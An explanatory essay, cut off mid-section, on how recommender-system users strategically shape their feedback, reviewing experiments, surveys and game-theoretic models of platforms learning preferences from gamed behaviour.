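# Learning what users want when they game their feedback: strategic users, recommender platforms and participatory methods

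## What is strategic feedback, and why does it matter to a recommender?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as videos, songs, posts or products, to show a particular person from far more than anyone could look through. YouTube, TikTok, Spotify and Amazon all depend on such systems. The companies cannot observe what a user wants, so they infer it from what the user did with earlier recommendations, and a user who knows this can influence what they are shown next. Strategic feedback is behaviour that a user chooses partly for its effect on later recommendations. For example, someone might skip an enjoyable video to avoid getting twenty more like it, or "like" a dull song to get recommendations of the band's better ones. Strategic feedback can complicate every form of preference elicitation, which is researchers' term for any procedure that finds out what a person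 wants by observing, asking or both.

### From behaviour to predictions

Platforms collect implicit feedback, which is behaviour they record as a sign of preference, such as clicks, skips and viewing time. They also collect explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, such as likes, ratings and taps on "not interested". YouTube says it uses more than 80 billion signals a day, and lists watch history, search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys among the main ones. It says it added viewing time in 2012, after learning that people clicked on videos they did not then watch. It treats longer viewing as a sign that the viewer valued the video more.

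A ranking rule then turns the signals into a feed. X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its For You feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In the May version that X (2026) documents, a model uses a user's past engagement to predict the probability of fifteen actions for each candidate post, including liking it, lingering on it, choosing "not interested" and blocking its author. The post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities, with positive weights for welcome actions and negative weights for hostile ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like and −20 for a block, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block would score 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which would move it down the feed.

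Any one person has reacted to only a sliver of the catalogue, so platforms fill the gaps with other people's reactions. This is collaborative filtering: predicting one user's preferences from the behaviour of users who seem similar. *Towards Global, Socio-Economic, and Culturally Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the picture of a neighbourhood, in which people with similar feedback count as neighbours. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, describe a common design that does the same work with geometry. Every user and every item becomes a point in a shared space, and the system estimates a user's affinity for an item from how well the two points line up, for instance by multiplying their coordinates pairwise and adding the results. Put a viewer at (0.9, 0.2) and a cat video at (0.8, 0.1), and the estimate is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A cookery video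 at (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.27. (Real systems use many more coordinates, and nobody labels them "animals" or "food".)

The points come from training. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, write the task as choosing a function f that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over all recorded pairs (u, i) of ψ( f(u, i), r_ui )

Here r_ui is the feedback that user u gave on item i, and ψ measures how far the prediction is from that feedback. In the feedback loop, the platform recommends items, the user reacts, and the platform retrains on the reaction and recommends again.

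The function f takes a user and an item as inputs, but not the algorithm that chose the item. Leaving out the algorithm amounts to what *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls an exogeneity assumption, which is that a user's response depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that chose it. Under this assumption, someone who skips a YouTube video would have skipped it under any other algorithm, so YouTube can attribute the skip to taste. A platform also relies on the assumption when it uses data gathered under its current algorithm to predict how people would behave under a new one. Engineers rarely need to state the assumption, but *Neural Autoregressive Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback* (2016) comes close when it says that explicit feedback "accurately reflects a user's preference over an item".

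### Naive and strategic users

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, give the definitions that make the assumption testable. At each step the platform shows an item Z, the user responds with a behaviour B (watch to the end, skip after five seconds, watch and press "like"), and the user receives a payoff U(Z, B). A naive user looks only at the item on the screen:

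naive policy: choose the B that maximises U(Z, B)

A strategic user expects T rounds and holds a belief about how the algorithm turns past behaviour into the next recommendation:

strategic policy: choose the way of responding that maximises the expected value of U(Z_1, B_1) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

The expectation is over the recommendations the user thinks each way of responding would bring. When T = 1, the two policies are the same. If the user's beliefs about the algorithm change, only the strategic policy changes, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

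The earlier paper by Cen and colleagues differs in detail. Its strategic user cares about where the recommendations finally settle, plans for the worst possible outcome, and incurs a penalty for departing from naive behaviour. Leaving out the sum over time avoids some difficult calculations. It also fits their view that users think about how a platform will use their data without much regard for when.

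Cen and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cat video. The numbers here are invented to show the reasoning. A viewer is offered a cat video and will then get ten more recommendations. Watching a cat video is worth 1 to her, and skipping any video is worth 0. The platform's usual mix, which includes travel and cookery, is worth an average of 2 per video. She believes that if she watches this video, the platform will recommend only cat videos.

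A naive viewer compares 1 with 0 and watches. A strategic viewer believes that watching brings 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 in total and skipping brings 0 + 10 × 2 = 20, so she skips a video she would have liked.

She may prefer to skip even if she is not confident that watching will bring a flood of cats. If she gives the flood a probability p, and expects the usual mix otherwise, watching is worth 1 + 10 × (2 − p), or 21 − 10p, so skipping is better whenever p is above 0.1. Her choice depends on what she believes, whether or not the real algorithm works that way.

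The platform records her skip as a dislike. Suppose watching counts as 1 and skipping as 0, and she is at the point (0.9, 0.2) from before. The model predicted 0.74 but the recorded value is 0, so training shifts both her point and the video's. A single standard correction with a step size of 0.1 moves the video from (0.8, 0.1) to about (0.73, 0.09). This lowers the model's estimate of interest from 0.67 to 0.61 for a second viewer, at (0.8, 0.3), who has never seen the video. One skip barely matters, but if many cat-lovers skip for the same reason, the model will also underestimate the interest of viewers who weren't trying to steer their recommendations.

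Suppose the platform now promises to keep cat videos at their usual share of the feed, whatever anyone watches, and she believes it. Watching is now worth 1 + 20 = 21 and skipping 20, so she watches, even though her taste, the video and the payoff from watching haven't changed. An analyst who used the old records to forecast the new policy's effect would have predicted a skip.

Her belief about what the platform tracks also determines which signal becomes misleading. If she thinks it tracks viewing time, she cuts the video short. If she thinks only likes count, she watches to the end but withholds the like, so her viewing time is still a fair guide to how much she enjoyed it. Two people with identical tastes can therefore leave different records because they have heard different things about the algorithm, sometimes from a good source. When Twitter published an earlier ranking formula, the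 Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted the high weight on negative feedback and concluded that users could improve their feeds by "teaching the algorithm what you don't want".

### Exaggerating in order to be understood

A user who skips a cat video they like, because they don't want the next ten videos to be about cats, misreports their opinion of that video but accurately signals what they want to see next. Much of what strategic users do is similarly meant to help the recommender understand them rather than work against it.

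*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) studies a platform that wants exactly what its users want, and finds that users still have reason to misrepresent themselves. During the cold start, the period in which a platform knows little about a user and shows varied items to learn, it has to infer the user's tastes from a few noisy reactions. In an invented example, a listener enjoys 60% of punk songs and 40% of pop songs, and a platform plays five of each and then commits to whichever genre gets more likes. If the listener presses like on exactly the songs they enjoy, punk wins about 63% of the time, pop wins 17% of the time, and the two tie the other 20%. If the listener instead likes all five punk songs and no pop songs, the platform always commits to punk, the genre they prefer, even though about four of the ten reactions it recorded are false.

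Some users describe choosing their feedback to steer the recommender. A TikTok user told Haupt and colleagues, "I am careful to watch completely videos that fall under the correct category", even when a particular video didn't interest them. A participant in the music study by Cen and colleagues gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love the band and wanted more punk. Haupt and colleagues connect this behaviour to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from AI research in which a person acts to teach a machine a goal and the machine then helps to achieve it. A good teacher picks clear examples over typical ones, so a recommender that treats those examples as typical can misjudge what the user wants.

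Boutilier and colleagues at Google Research do not think this matters much in practice. They expect users to behave "for the most part" non-strategically and to pick whatever they like best from what is on offer. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Boutilier and colleagues call it planning when a listener plays a less preferred track to get more of that artist, so long as the listener trusts the system or takes its policy as fixed. They reserve "strategic" for someone working against a system with other interests. Under the definitions above, the listener is strategic in both cases, because the record misrepresents their taste. The rest of the disagreement is about how often users behave this way. The music-player experiment counts against the Google view, because people changed their behaviour according to what the researchers told them about the algorithm.

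### Errors, impulses, fake accounts and loan applications

Several other things also make behaviour differ from preference. A useful test for strategic feedback is to ask what the person would do if the platform stopped learning from their behaviour (setting T to 1 in the formula). In that case, the cat-lover would watch the video.

Random error would continue as before. Zhang and colleagues give accidental clicks and gift purchases as examples of what they call natural noise. A person who buys a gift isn't trying to influence the algorithm, and the record reflects someone else's taste. The same buyer becomes strategic when they open a private browsing window to keep the gift out of their recommendations.

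Impulsive behavior would also persist without an algorithm. A person who watches junk until two in the morning and regrets it would still be in conflict with themselves. Cen and colleagues explicitly distinguish such inconsistent preferences from steering, which depends on what a user believes about the algorithm. One person can have inconsistent preferences and also steer, for example by skipping a tempting video to avoid more temptation tomorrow.

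Fake accounts differ from real users who game their feedback because they have no tastes to misreport. Zhang and colleagues explain that attackers create them to promote an item, bury it or degrade the whole system. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes this poisoning from individuals steering their own recommendations and from real users coordinating. Users who coordinate can have generous motives; *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who distort their ratings to benefit others.

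Theorists most often confuse strategic feedback with strategic classification, which Podimata surveys in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*. In strategic classification, a decision-maker announces a rule, and a person alters the features they report to maximise the value of the resulting decision minus the cost of the change. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit accounts to raise their credit score. (Some changes are real improvements, as when a college applicant studies harder, and a sensible rule would encourage those.) The loan applicant wants to be approved whether or not they deserve it, whereas a recommender's user generally wants the platform to get the answer right. Whether the applicant is creditworthy is also a fact independent of what anyone reports, while a recommender is trying to estimate the user's own taste. Cen and colleagues grant that a later variant, in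 which people adapt to obtain the correct decision, is closer to their own model. But that variant covers a single prediction, whereas the users in their model know that the platform will later train on their current behaviour.

### Robust to what?

Papers on all of these problems aim for "robust" recommenders, but they define the word differently. Zhang and colleagues call a system robust if adding a limited amount of bad data to the training set changes its performance on clean test data by no more than a set tolerance. They divide the bad data into natural noise and malicious attack. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) similarly separates adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which also covers sparse and unbalanced data. The cat-lover doesn't fit comfortably into either scheme, because she is a real customer who acts on purpose but means no harm.

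The usual remedies would work badly for her. One family of methods for reducing noise finds interactions that look out of character and corrects them. It could well delete the thumbs-up that the Blink-182 fan went out of their way to give. Some fraud detectors score accounts by how far their ratings are from each item's average, and people who exaggerate to make themselves clear will give ratings that are further from it.

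Robustness to self-interested steering needs a different definition, and strategic classification offers an outline of one. Podimata describes the robust rule as the one that makes the smallest error after people have responded to it. The distortion then depends on the rule, because each change to the algorithm gives users a new reason to behave differently. A limit on the amount of bad data, fixed in advance, does not capture this. Cen and colleagues give a hypothetical example at Facebook. The company notices that people ration their likes, so it starts measuring how long they pause on each post, hoping they don't manage that signal too. Users find out and become careful about how they scroll.

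## Do people really act to steer their recommendations?

The cat-lover in the examples above is invented. To test whether real people behave like her, a researcher has to change what people believe about an algorithm, hold everything else fixed, and see whether their behaviour changes. If a live platform like TikTok changed its algorithm, people would also see different videos, so a researcher couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the videos or to the algorithm. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by building a music player that chose songs at random and telling different people different things about how it worked.

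### The music-player experiment

The researchers recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online panel for paid studies. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 with extreme values, leaving 657. A little under half of them were 35 or younger, and about 70% used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player had buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart a song, and a bar for jumping ahead. The researchers had bought the 196 available songs from the iTunes charts in 16 genres. Participants' actions did not affect which songs came next.

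The researchers randomly varied two things. The first was the stated purpose of the study. Half the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what the general population likes, and that a short survey would follow. In the model's terms, the first group had a longer horizon T.

The second factor was what participants were told the algorithm tracked. In the first session, everyone was told to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora, which gave a baseline. Before the second session, some read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and the rest got the original instruction again. Combining these three descriptions with the two purposes made six groups, a "3-by-2" design.

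The participants did not behave the same way in all six, as naive users would have. Those who had read that likes counted pressed like or dislike 11.7 times on average, against 6.4 times for those who had read that listening time counted. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9 and its body gives the increase as 80%; the two averages give a ratio of 1.83.) The songs came from the same pool and the buttons were identical, so a platform that took the presses at face value would conclude that the first group had nearly twice as many opinions about music.

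The table shows the effect of each message. Effects in the first two columns are relative to people who got no new information about the algorithm, and those in the last column are relative to people who expected no recommendations.

| Behaviour in the second session | "Likes count more" | "Listening time counts more" | Promise of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes plus dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
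| Skips within five seconds | no clear effect | no clear effect | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player's dashboard | no clear effect | no clear effect | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song (log scale) | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.2 |
| Spread of listening times (log scale) | −0.2 (p = .06) | +0.2 (p = .06) | −0.3 |

The −3.0 is the most informative result in the table because nobody had mentioned likes to that group. They seem to have arrived believing that music services learn from likes, and to have given fewer likes once they read that this one was learning from something else.

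The evidence on listening time is much weaker. Someone using listening time to steer their recommendations would listen longer to songs they want more of and skip the others sooner, so their listening times would vary more. The spread changed in the predicted directions, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and average listening times barely changed. This may be partly because a like takes a fraction of a second, while sitting through a dull song uses up a good part of a five-minute session.

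Participants who were promised recommendations also pressed every button more often and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think they gave up some enjoyment of the music to sift through it quickly and teach the algorithm. People who skip more hear more songs and so have more chances to press like, but the researchers reached the same conclusion when they analyzed likes and dislikes per song.

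### Strategy or obligingness?

Participants in experiments sometimes guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and the instruction about likes could easily cause one.

Cen and colleagues' best reply is based on how participants responded to the promise of recommendations. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, which made it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing it with, and the description did not reveal which behaviours mattered. Participants who were promised recommendations still made more dashboard clicks, which no instruction mentioned. The promise also changed behaviour among people who had read nothing about how the algorithm learned.

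They also point to a difference by age. The promise led participants under 35 to make 5.6 extra fast skips, and older participants to make 1.3. The older group instead added more likes and dashboard clicks. A wish to please the experimenter would not obviously produce this age difference, but this was one of many subgroup comparisons (p = .03). The researchers had also planned to divide the sample at age 25, but changed the cutoff to 35 because only 72 participants were younger than 25.

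They overstate one result when they cite the change in listening-time variation among people who had read about likes as a significant effect on a behaviour the instructions didn't mention. Their reported p-value is .06. The argument is only slightly weaker without this result, because the drop in likes in the listening-time group supports the same point with far stronger statistics.

Strategic users should care what the algorithm tracks only if they expect recommendations from it. The messages about likes and listening time should therefore have had much more effect on people who expected recommendations than on people who didn't. Cen and colleagues tested for this interaction on every outcome and, to their surprise, found no strong evidence of it. They suggest that people already believe likes carry the most weight, and use more of them when they have something to gain, whatever a study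 tells them. They also note that people who strategise on Spotify every day may do it out of habit, even when they won't get recommendations.

A simpler explanation is that people who agree to help a machine learn about music will give whichever kind of feedback they think it learns from, whether or not they are rewarded. That would still break the exogeneity assumption, but it would be weaker evidence that people plan ahead for their own benefit. The promise of recommendations is a better test of planning, and one further result from it suggests that people do plan ahead. The promise added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music services more than once a week, who had the most to gain from good recommendations, against 1.5 among lighter users (p = .03).

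### What people say they do

We can't tell from an average effect how many people steer their recommendations. The average is the same whether ten people each add four likes or one of the ten adds forty. Researchers have had to ask users whether they steer in order to count how many do.

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described doing so on their own platforms, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are uncertain, partly because the question gave examples of steering and followed an experiment on the same subject. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate runs, and the reported standard deviation on the 47% is 19 percentage points, so a fair summary is that somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds of participants try to steer their algorithm.

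Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in December 2022 and January 2023. Around 60 described doing something to influence their feed. Here too the wording encouraged such answers, because asking "Which actions do you take to curate" the feed assumes that people take some. Many of the actions were also mild. About 21% made sure to watch what they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows or the "not interested" button as intended.

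The same survey contains a better question. Haupt and colleagues asked what people would do differently if TikTok had a private mode that did not record what they watched. This is close to the test for strategic feedback given earlier. Most respondents, 59 of the 100, said nothing would change. Fourteen of those gave the reason that they wanted to keep their personalised feed. Another 28 said they would watch different things:

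- 10 would watch videos they did not want anyone to associate with them, such as embarrassing ones;
- 9 would watch things they liked but did not want clogging their feed;
- 9 would explore more new topics.

Embarrassment is mostly about privacy, so 18 of the 100 is a reasonable count of people who avoid watching something because of what TikTok would show them next. The gap between 18 and 60 makes sense if many users add signals to influence the algorithm but few give up videos they want to see. The sample was also older than TikTok's audience, and people are not always good at predicting what they would do.

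*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can stand in for particular people in surveys, and one of its 19 studies was about recommender systems. In that study, 53% of 234 TikTok users and 54% of 392 Netflix users said they rate videos in order to see more or fewer like them. When asked how they react to content they don't want to see again, 51% of the TikTok users and 31% of the Netflix users said they scroll past it faster than they otherwise would, or change how they interact with other content. The phrase "faster than I otherwise would" specifies a departure from naive behaviour, which the questions in earlier surveys mostly did not do.

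The "digital twins" in that study were language models, each given one participant's answers to more than 500 questions. Their responses badly overstated steering. Among the Netflix twins, 99.5% of responses reported rating things to influence recommendations, and 94% reported reacting strategically to unwanted content, about three times the human rate. A company that used simulated customers to measure steering would greatly overestimate how common it is.

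Some of this behaviour is aimed at other people's feeds. In the survey behind *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 of 100 people had acted, or chosen not to act, to influence what others would see.

### Folk theories

Platforms do not give users instructions like those in the music experiment, so users rely on their own ideas of how the algorithm works, which researchers call folk theories. People form these theories from experience, gossip and guesswork, and are often unsure of them. One of Haupt and colleagues' respondents said they click on a video, leave, click again and then search for the topic, and added, "I don't know if that actually works but it seems to".

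Some folk theories are about which topics the algorithm groups together. Haupt and colleagues asked people which video they would engage with if they wanted more sport in their feed: a beard-cutting tutorial, a song performance in a historic venue or a makeup tutorial. Most chose the beard tutorial. When the goal was to see less makeup, most chose a breakdown of an American football game over dog training or a romantic comedy. More than half explained their choices by gender, on the theory that TikTok sorts content into what men watch and what women watch. A sports fan with this theory might watch a beard video to get more sport, and so create a record of interest in grooming.

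Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms, mainly Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu (RedNote, a photo and video app). Most were between 18 and 25. They coined the term "intentional implicit feedback" for actions that users take to send the platform a message, but that the platform records as natural behaviour. Twenty interviewees ignored or swiped past posts for this purpose, 19 ran searches, 14 clicked on posts and 12 stopped using the app for a while or switched to another. One of the 12 had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, found his feed full of AI, and stayed away until there was less of it. Only two used likes this way, although likes were the main tool in the music experiment. People on these apps mostly saw a like as a way to say thank you.

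Interviewees tended to choose signals based on what they wanted to change. They used indirect signals, such as searches, in 24 of the 29 cases where they were trying to make a repetitive feed more varied. When they wanted to get rid of offensive or low-quality posts, they used the explicit buttons in 10 of 12 cases.

Interviewees sometimes avoided the feedback buttons out of consideration for others. One woman swiped past posts instead of marking them "Not interested" because she thought that if many people marked them, the posts might not reach those who needed them. A man who already followed badminton spent extra time on snowboarding videos because snowboarding was his new interest, so his viewing times no longer reflected how he felt about the two sports. Another interviewee believed the app was eavesdropping and talked loudly about topics near the phone.

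These interviews are good evidence that some users know they can influence their recommendations and want to, but poor evidence of how common this is, because Li and colleagues recruited active users, partly through other participants. Much of the behaviour they describe is also what a naive user would do. Someone who swipes past a boring video to inform the algorithm would probably have swiped past it anyway, so the swipe still reflects their taste accurately. The snowboarder, by contrast, changed his viewing to send the algorithm a signal. Even in these conversations about shaping a feed, the researchers counted 198 pairings of a behaviour with a purpose, and in 105 of them the person did not intend to influence recommendations.

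### The sceptics' case

Boutilier and colleagues write that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all", is probably limited. They expect far more of it from creators and sellers, who have money at stake. In *Recommender Ecosystems*, a shorter version of the same paper, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz say that strategic reporting by users "may be rare".

Besides defining "strategic" more narrowly, they argue that users rarely think through the full workings of a system with millions of other people in it, so they will not behave like the calculating players of game theory. That is surely right, but users can steer their recommendations without such calculation. The snowboarder only needed to believe that the app tracks viewing time. In the music experiment, people both under and over 35 changed how they used likes after reading a sentence or two.

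Boutilier and colleagues state an expectation and give no measurements. Existing measurements are hard to reconcile with "if existent at all". Across surveys with different samples, platforms and wordings, between a third and three-fifths of people say they do something to influence their recommendations. The sceptics could still be right that little recorded behaviour is distorted, because someone who steers once a week and watches naively the rest of the time counts as a "yes" in every survey but hardly affects the data. No one has published a good estimate of the share of recorded behaviour that is distorted.

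Platform logs alone can't show whether people act to steer their recommendations, because a strategic skip and a bored skip look the same in the data. Cen and colleagues call for field experiments, but the closest published one seems to address a different question. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, it boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. According to the researchers, the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, and the campaign revealed this, so the algorithm kept serving them more of it.

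As far as anyone knows, the viewers in that experiment were reacting to what the platform showed them, as naive users would, and not trying to steer it. But the result supports the premise behind steering, that a short burst of unusual behaviour can change a feed for weeks. Luo and colleagues also argue that routine feedback often changes nothing, because updating a recommendation policy is costly and weak signals fall into what they call an "inaction zone". That might explain why some of Li and colleagues' interviewees had to press "Not interested" several times before they saw a difference.

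### Changed behaviour and worse recommendations

Steering could be common without making platforms learn less. Cen and colleagues measured what people did, but did not test whether a recommender could infer their tastes better or worse from it. Participants never gave a separate, honest rating of each song against which to check those inferences.

More likes could simply mean better data for a platform. If every press in the experiment was sincere, the people who had read that likes mattered were just more diligent about pressing. Going from 6.4 presses to 11.7 would then cut the error in a simple estimate of someone's taste by about a quarter, since the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

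On the same rough assumptions, the gain would disappear if about one press in eight, at random, were the reverse of what the listener felt. But strategic presses are not random. The Blink-182 fan's thumbs-up was wrong about the song but right about the genre, so whether it helps or hurts depends on which the platform was trying to learn.

Steering also makes it harder for platforms to compare algorithms. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tries out a new algorithm and sees likes go up. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may like them less and be pressing the button more often to get the algorithm to recommend something else.

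## Why can gaming mislead a platform that wants what its users want?

People who steer their recommendations usually want better ones, and a well-meaning platform wants to provide them. Two theoretical papers from 2023 show how such a platform can still misjudge its users. In Cen and colleagues' paper on trustworthy algorithms, the platform has unlimited data about a user but sorts people into too few types. In Haupt and colleagues' model, the platform has suitable types but sees very little of each user before it has to choose a type. In both models, a user who responds honestly can get worse recommendations than one who pretends.

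Both models are Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds. Here, the platform announces how it will turn behaviour into recommendations, and users then decide how to behave. Both papers assume that users understand the announcement perfectly, and some of the results depend on that assumption.

### A horror fan who ignores comedies

Cen and colleagues' example is a film service that offers horror films and comedies. The service allows for three types of viewer: one clicks only on horror, one clicks only on comedies, and one clicks on anything. No type clicks every time. Suppose each clicks on a suitable film with probability 0.8. The service starts by giving every type some probability, and after each film it updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule:

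new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance that this type would have responded that way

It then recommends films in proportion to its estimate of how likely the viewer is to click on them, with an occasional random choice. A viewer it classifies as the horror-only type gets 99% horror, and one it classifies as the type that clicks on anything gets half horror and half comedy.

One viewer likes four in five horror films and one in five comedies. She gains 1 from clicking on a film she likes, loses 1 from clicking on one she dislikes, and gets 0 from ignoring a film. The service gains 1 from every click.

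Suppose she clicks on everything she likes. Her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only type, which never clicks on comedies, and her first click on a horror film rules out the comedy-only type. The service concludes that she clicks on anything and sends her a half-and-half feed. Her average payoff per recommendation is

0.5 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 1/2

Now suppose she ignores every comedy, including the ones she likes. The horror-only type would always ignore a comedy, while the type that clicks on anything would do so only 20% of the time. Each ignored comedy therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "horror only" by five, and after three of them the odds have moved by a factor of 125. Her responses to horror films don't affect these odds, because both types click on horror equally often. She ends up with 99% horror, and her payoff is

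0.99 × 4/5 ≈ 0.79

Cen and colleagues round this to 4/5. The service earns the same amount, since it gains 1 from each of her clicks.

As long as the algorithm stays fixed, her steering can never make the service in this example worse off. If she were naive, she would click only on films she liked, so her payoff would equal the service's. She steers only if doing so brings her at least that much. When she steers, the service's payoff is at least as high as hers, because it counts every click as a gain. Cen and colleagues describe this kind of steering as a form of coordination between user and platform.

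She has a reason to steer the recommendations only because her tastes don't match the service's categories. If she liked horror films and no comedies, she would do best by clicking honestly. Cen and colleagues give the everyday example of a YouTube viewer who wants "junk" in some moods and "healthy" videos in others, when the platform can model only one mood. Such a viewer might use YouTube for only one mood, or keep two accounts, as some people reportedly do.

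The film example depends on the service assuming that a horror fan never clicks on a comedy. If the service instead assumed a 1% chance of such a click, our viewer, who likes one comedy in five, could click honestly. She would look more like a horror fan than like someone who clicks on anything, and her feed would still be about 99% horror. Looser categories don't remove the problem entirely, though, because a viewer who liked two comedies in five would still have to limit her clicks to about one in four.

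### Forecasting the effect of a new algorithm

The service now gets more clicks, but its records wrongly show a horror fan who has no interest in comedies. These records do no harm until the service uses them for something else. In an example from Cen and colleagues, it uses them to forecast the effect of a filter that shows toxic films less often.

The pattern of tastes in this example comes from their proof, and the other numbers are invented. The viewer likes three of the four horror films and two of the four comedies. The service picks a film at random 2% of the time and otherwise chooses according to her type. She ignores the comedies, gets almost nothing but horror, and clicks on about 74% of what she is shown.

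The filter would cut the weight of toxic films to a tenth. The toxic films are the three horror films she likes and the two comedies she dislikes. The service models her as someone who clicks on three in four horror films, whichever films they are, so it predicts that the filter would barely lower her clicks per recommendation, from 0.743 to 0.737. A service that wanted more clicks would therefore reject the filter.

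Once the filter is in place, her best response is to ignore horror and click on the two comedies she likes. The service then classifies her as a comedy fan, the filter hides most of the comedies she dislikes, and she clicks on 90% of her recommendations. An analyst using the raw click log would have forecast a collapse to 0.23, because the log shows that she never clicks on the one horror film that the filter doesn't hide.

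| | Clicks per recommendation |
|---|---|
| Before the filter | 0.74 |
| Forecast from the service's three types | 0.74 |
| Forecast from the raw click log | 0.23 |
| After the filter, once she has adapted | 0.90 |

Both forecasts depend on the exogeneity assumption. The log contains no sign that she likes any comedy, because under the old algorithm she had a reason to hide it.

Cen and colleagues say that strategic behaviour can "corrupt the platform's data", but they don't discuss a limit on the damage when the viewer and the platform want the same thing. The viewer could always carry on as she did before the filter, so she changes her behaviour only if that gets her more of what she likes, which benefits the platform too. A forecast that accurately describes her old behaviour can therefore be too low but never too high. The platform will turn down some good changes, but her steering won't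 lead it to adopt a bad one.

The paper also proves a more general theorem. Even if a platform's user types are detailed enough to describe almost any behaviour, and it changes its algorithm only slightly, its forecast for some user can be wrong by nearly the largest possible amount. With naive users, by contrast, the forecast error shrinks towards zero as the types become more detailed, provided the algorithm treats similar users similarly.

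But the proof uses an unusual user who hardly shares the platform's goals. The user's payoff is (V − c)², where V is the platform's payoff and c is a constant. This user does best when the platform does either very well or very badly, and a tiny change to the algorithm can switch the user from pursuing one outcome to pursuing the other.

If the user's payoff is the same as the platform's, small changes to the algorithm are fairly safe. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a new algorithm changes 1% of recommendations. The payoff from any given way of responding then changes by at most 0.01, so the best achievable payoff does too. When interests are aligned and user types are detailed, large errors require large changes, such as a filter that removes most of what someone clicks on.

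### How adding a type of user can backfire

Cen and colleagues prove that when a platform misreads people because it has too few types, adding more can leave both the platform and its users worse off.

The service again has four horror films and four comedies, but the viewer now likes two of the horror films and one of the comedies. The service's three viewer types each click on 99% of the films that suit them. If she ignores the comedy she likes, the service classifies her as a horror fan and gives her a feed in which she likes half the films, so she and the service each earn about 1/2.

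The service then adds a fourth type, which clicks on anything half the time. Suppose it shows her each of the eight films once and she behaves as before:

- She ignores two horror films. A horror fan would ignore each with probability 1%, and the new type with probability 50%, so together they favour the new type by 50 × 50 = 2,500 to 1.
- She clicks on two horror films and ignores four comedies. Each of these six responses is about twice as likely from a horror fan, so together they favour "horror fan" by about 63 to 1.

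Overall, the evidence favours the new type by about 40 to 1. The service concludes that she will watch anything, but without much enthusiasm, and sends her a half-and-half feed. To pass for a horror fan again, she would have to click on horror films she dislikes, and she would lose more by doing so than she would gain from the better feed. Her best option is to click honestly, which gives her and the service a payoff of 3/8 each.

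A naive viewer would have received 3/8 before and after the change. The strategic viewer loses because the service's crude types had let her pass for a horror fan. The problem was which type the service added, not the added detail itself. If the new type had instead clicked on half of horror films and no comedies, she could have kept her horror feed. But a service that doesn't know who is steering, or how, can't easily tell which new type will help.

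### Why a minority might avoid content it likes

Cen and colleagues model a single user, so her false record affects nobody else. In Haupt and colleagues' model, the platform shares its users' payoffs but learns about groups, so one user's behaviour can change how it interprets another's.

Their model has three phases. The platform first commits to a rule for turning what people consume into recommendations. Then, in a cold start, it shows each user a random mixture of content. Finally, it uses the rule to recommend one kind of content to each user.

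A user's taste for each kind of content is the probability θ that they like an item of that kind. Their plan for that kind is the probability a that they consume an item when they see one. Consuming a liked item is worth 1, consuming a disliked item costs 1, and skipping is worth 0. If the platform shows three kinds of content equally often, the expected payoff from each kind during the cold start is

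(1/3) × (2 × min(θ, a) − a)

This is highest when a = θ, which means consuming exactly what one likes.

The platform sees only how many items of each kind a user consumed. The count for each kind follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with an average of a/3, so the chance of consuming nothing of that kind is e^(−a/3). Even someone who consumed everything would average only one item in total, so many users finish the cold start with a blank record.

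Haupt and colleagues are most concerned with an outcome they call a naive-platform equilibrium. The platform assumes that everyone consumed honestly and chooses the rule that would be best if that were true. Users know the rule and choose the plans that serve them best. In equilibrium, the rule and the plans fit each other, so neither side has a reason to change.

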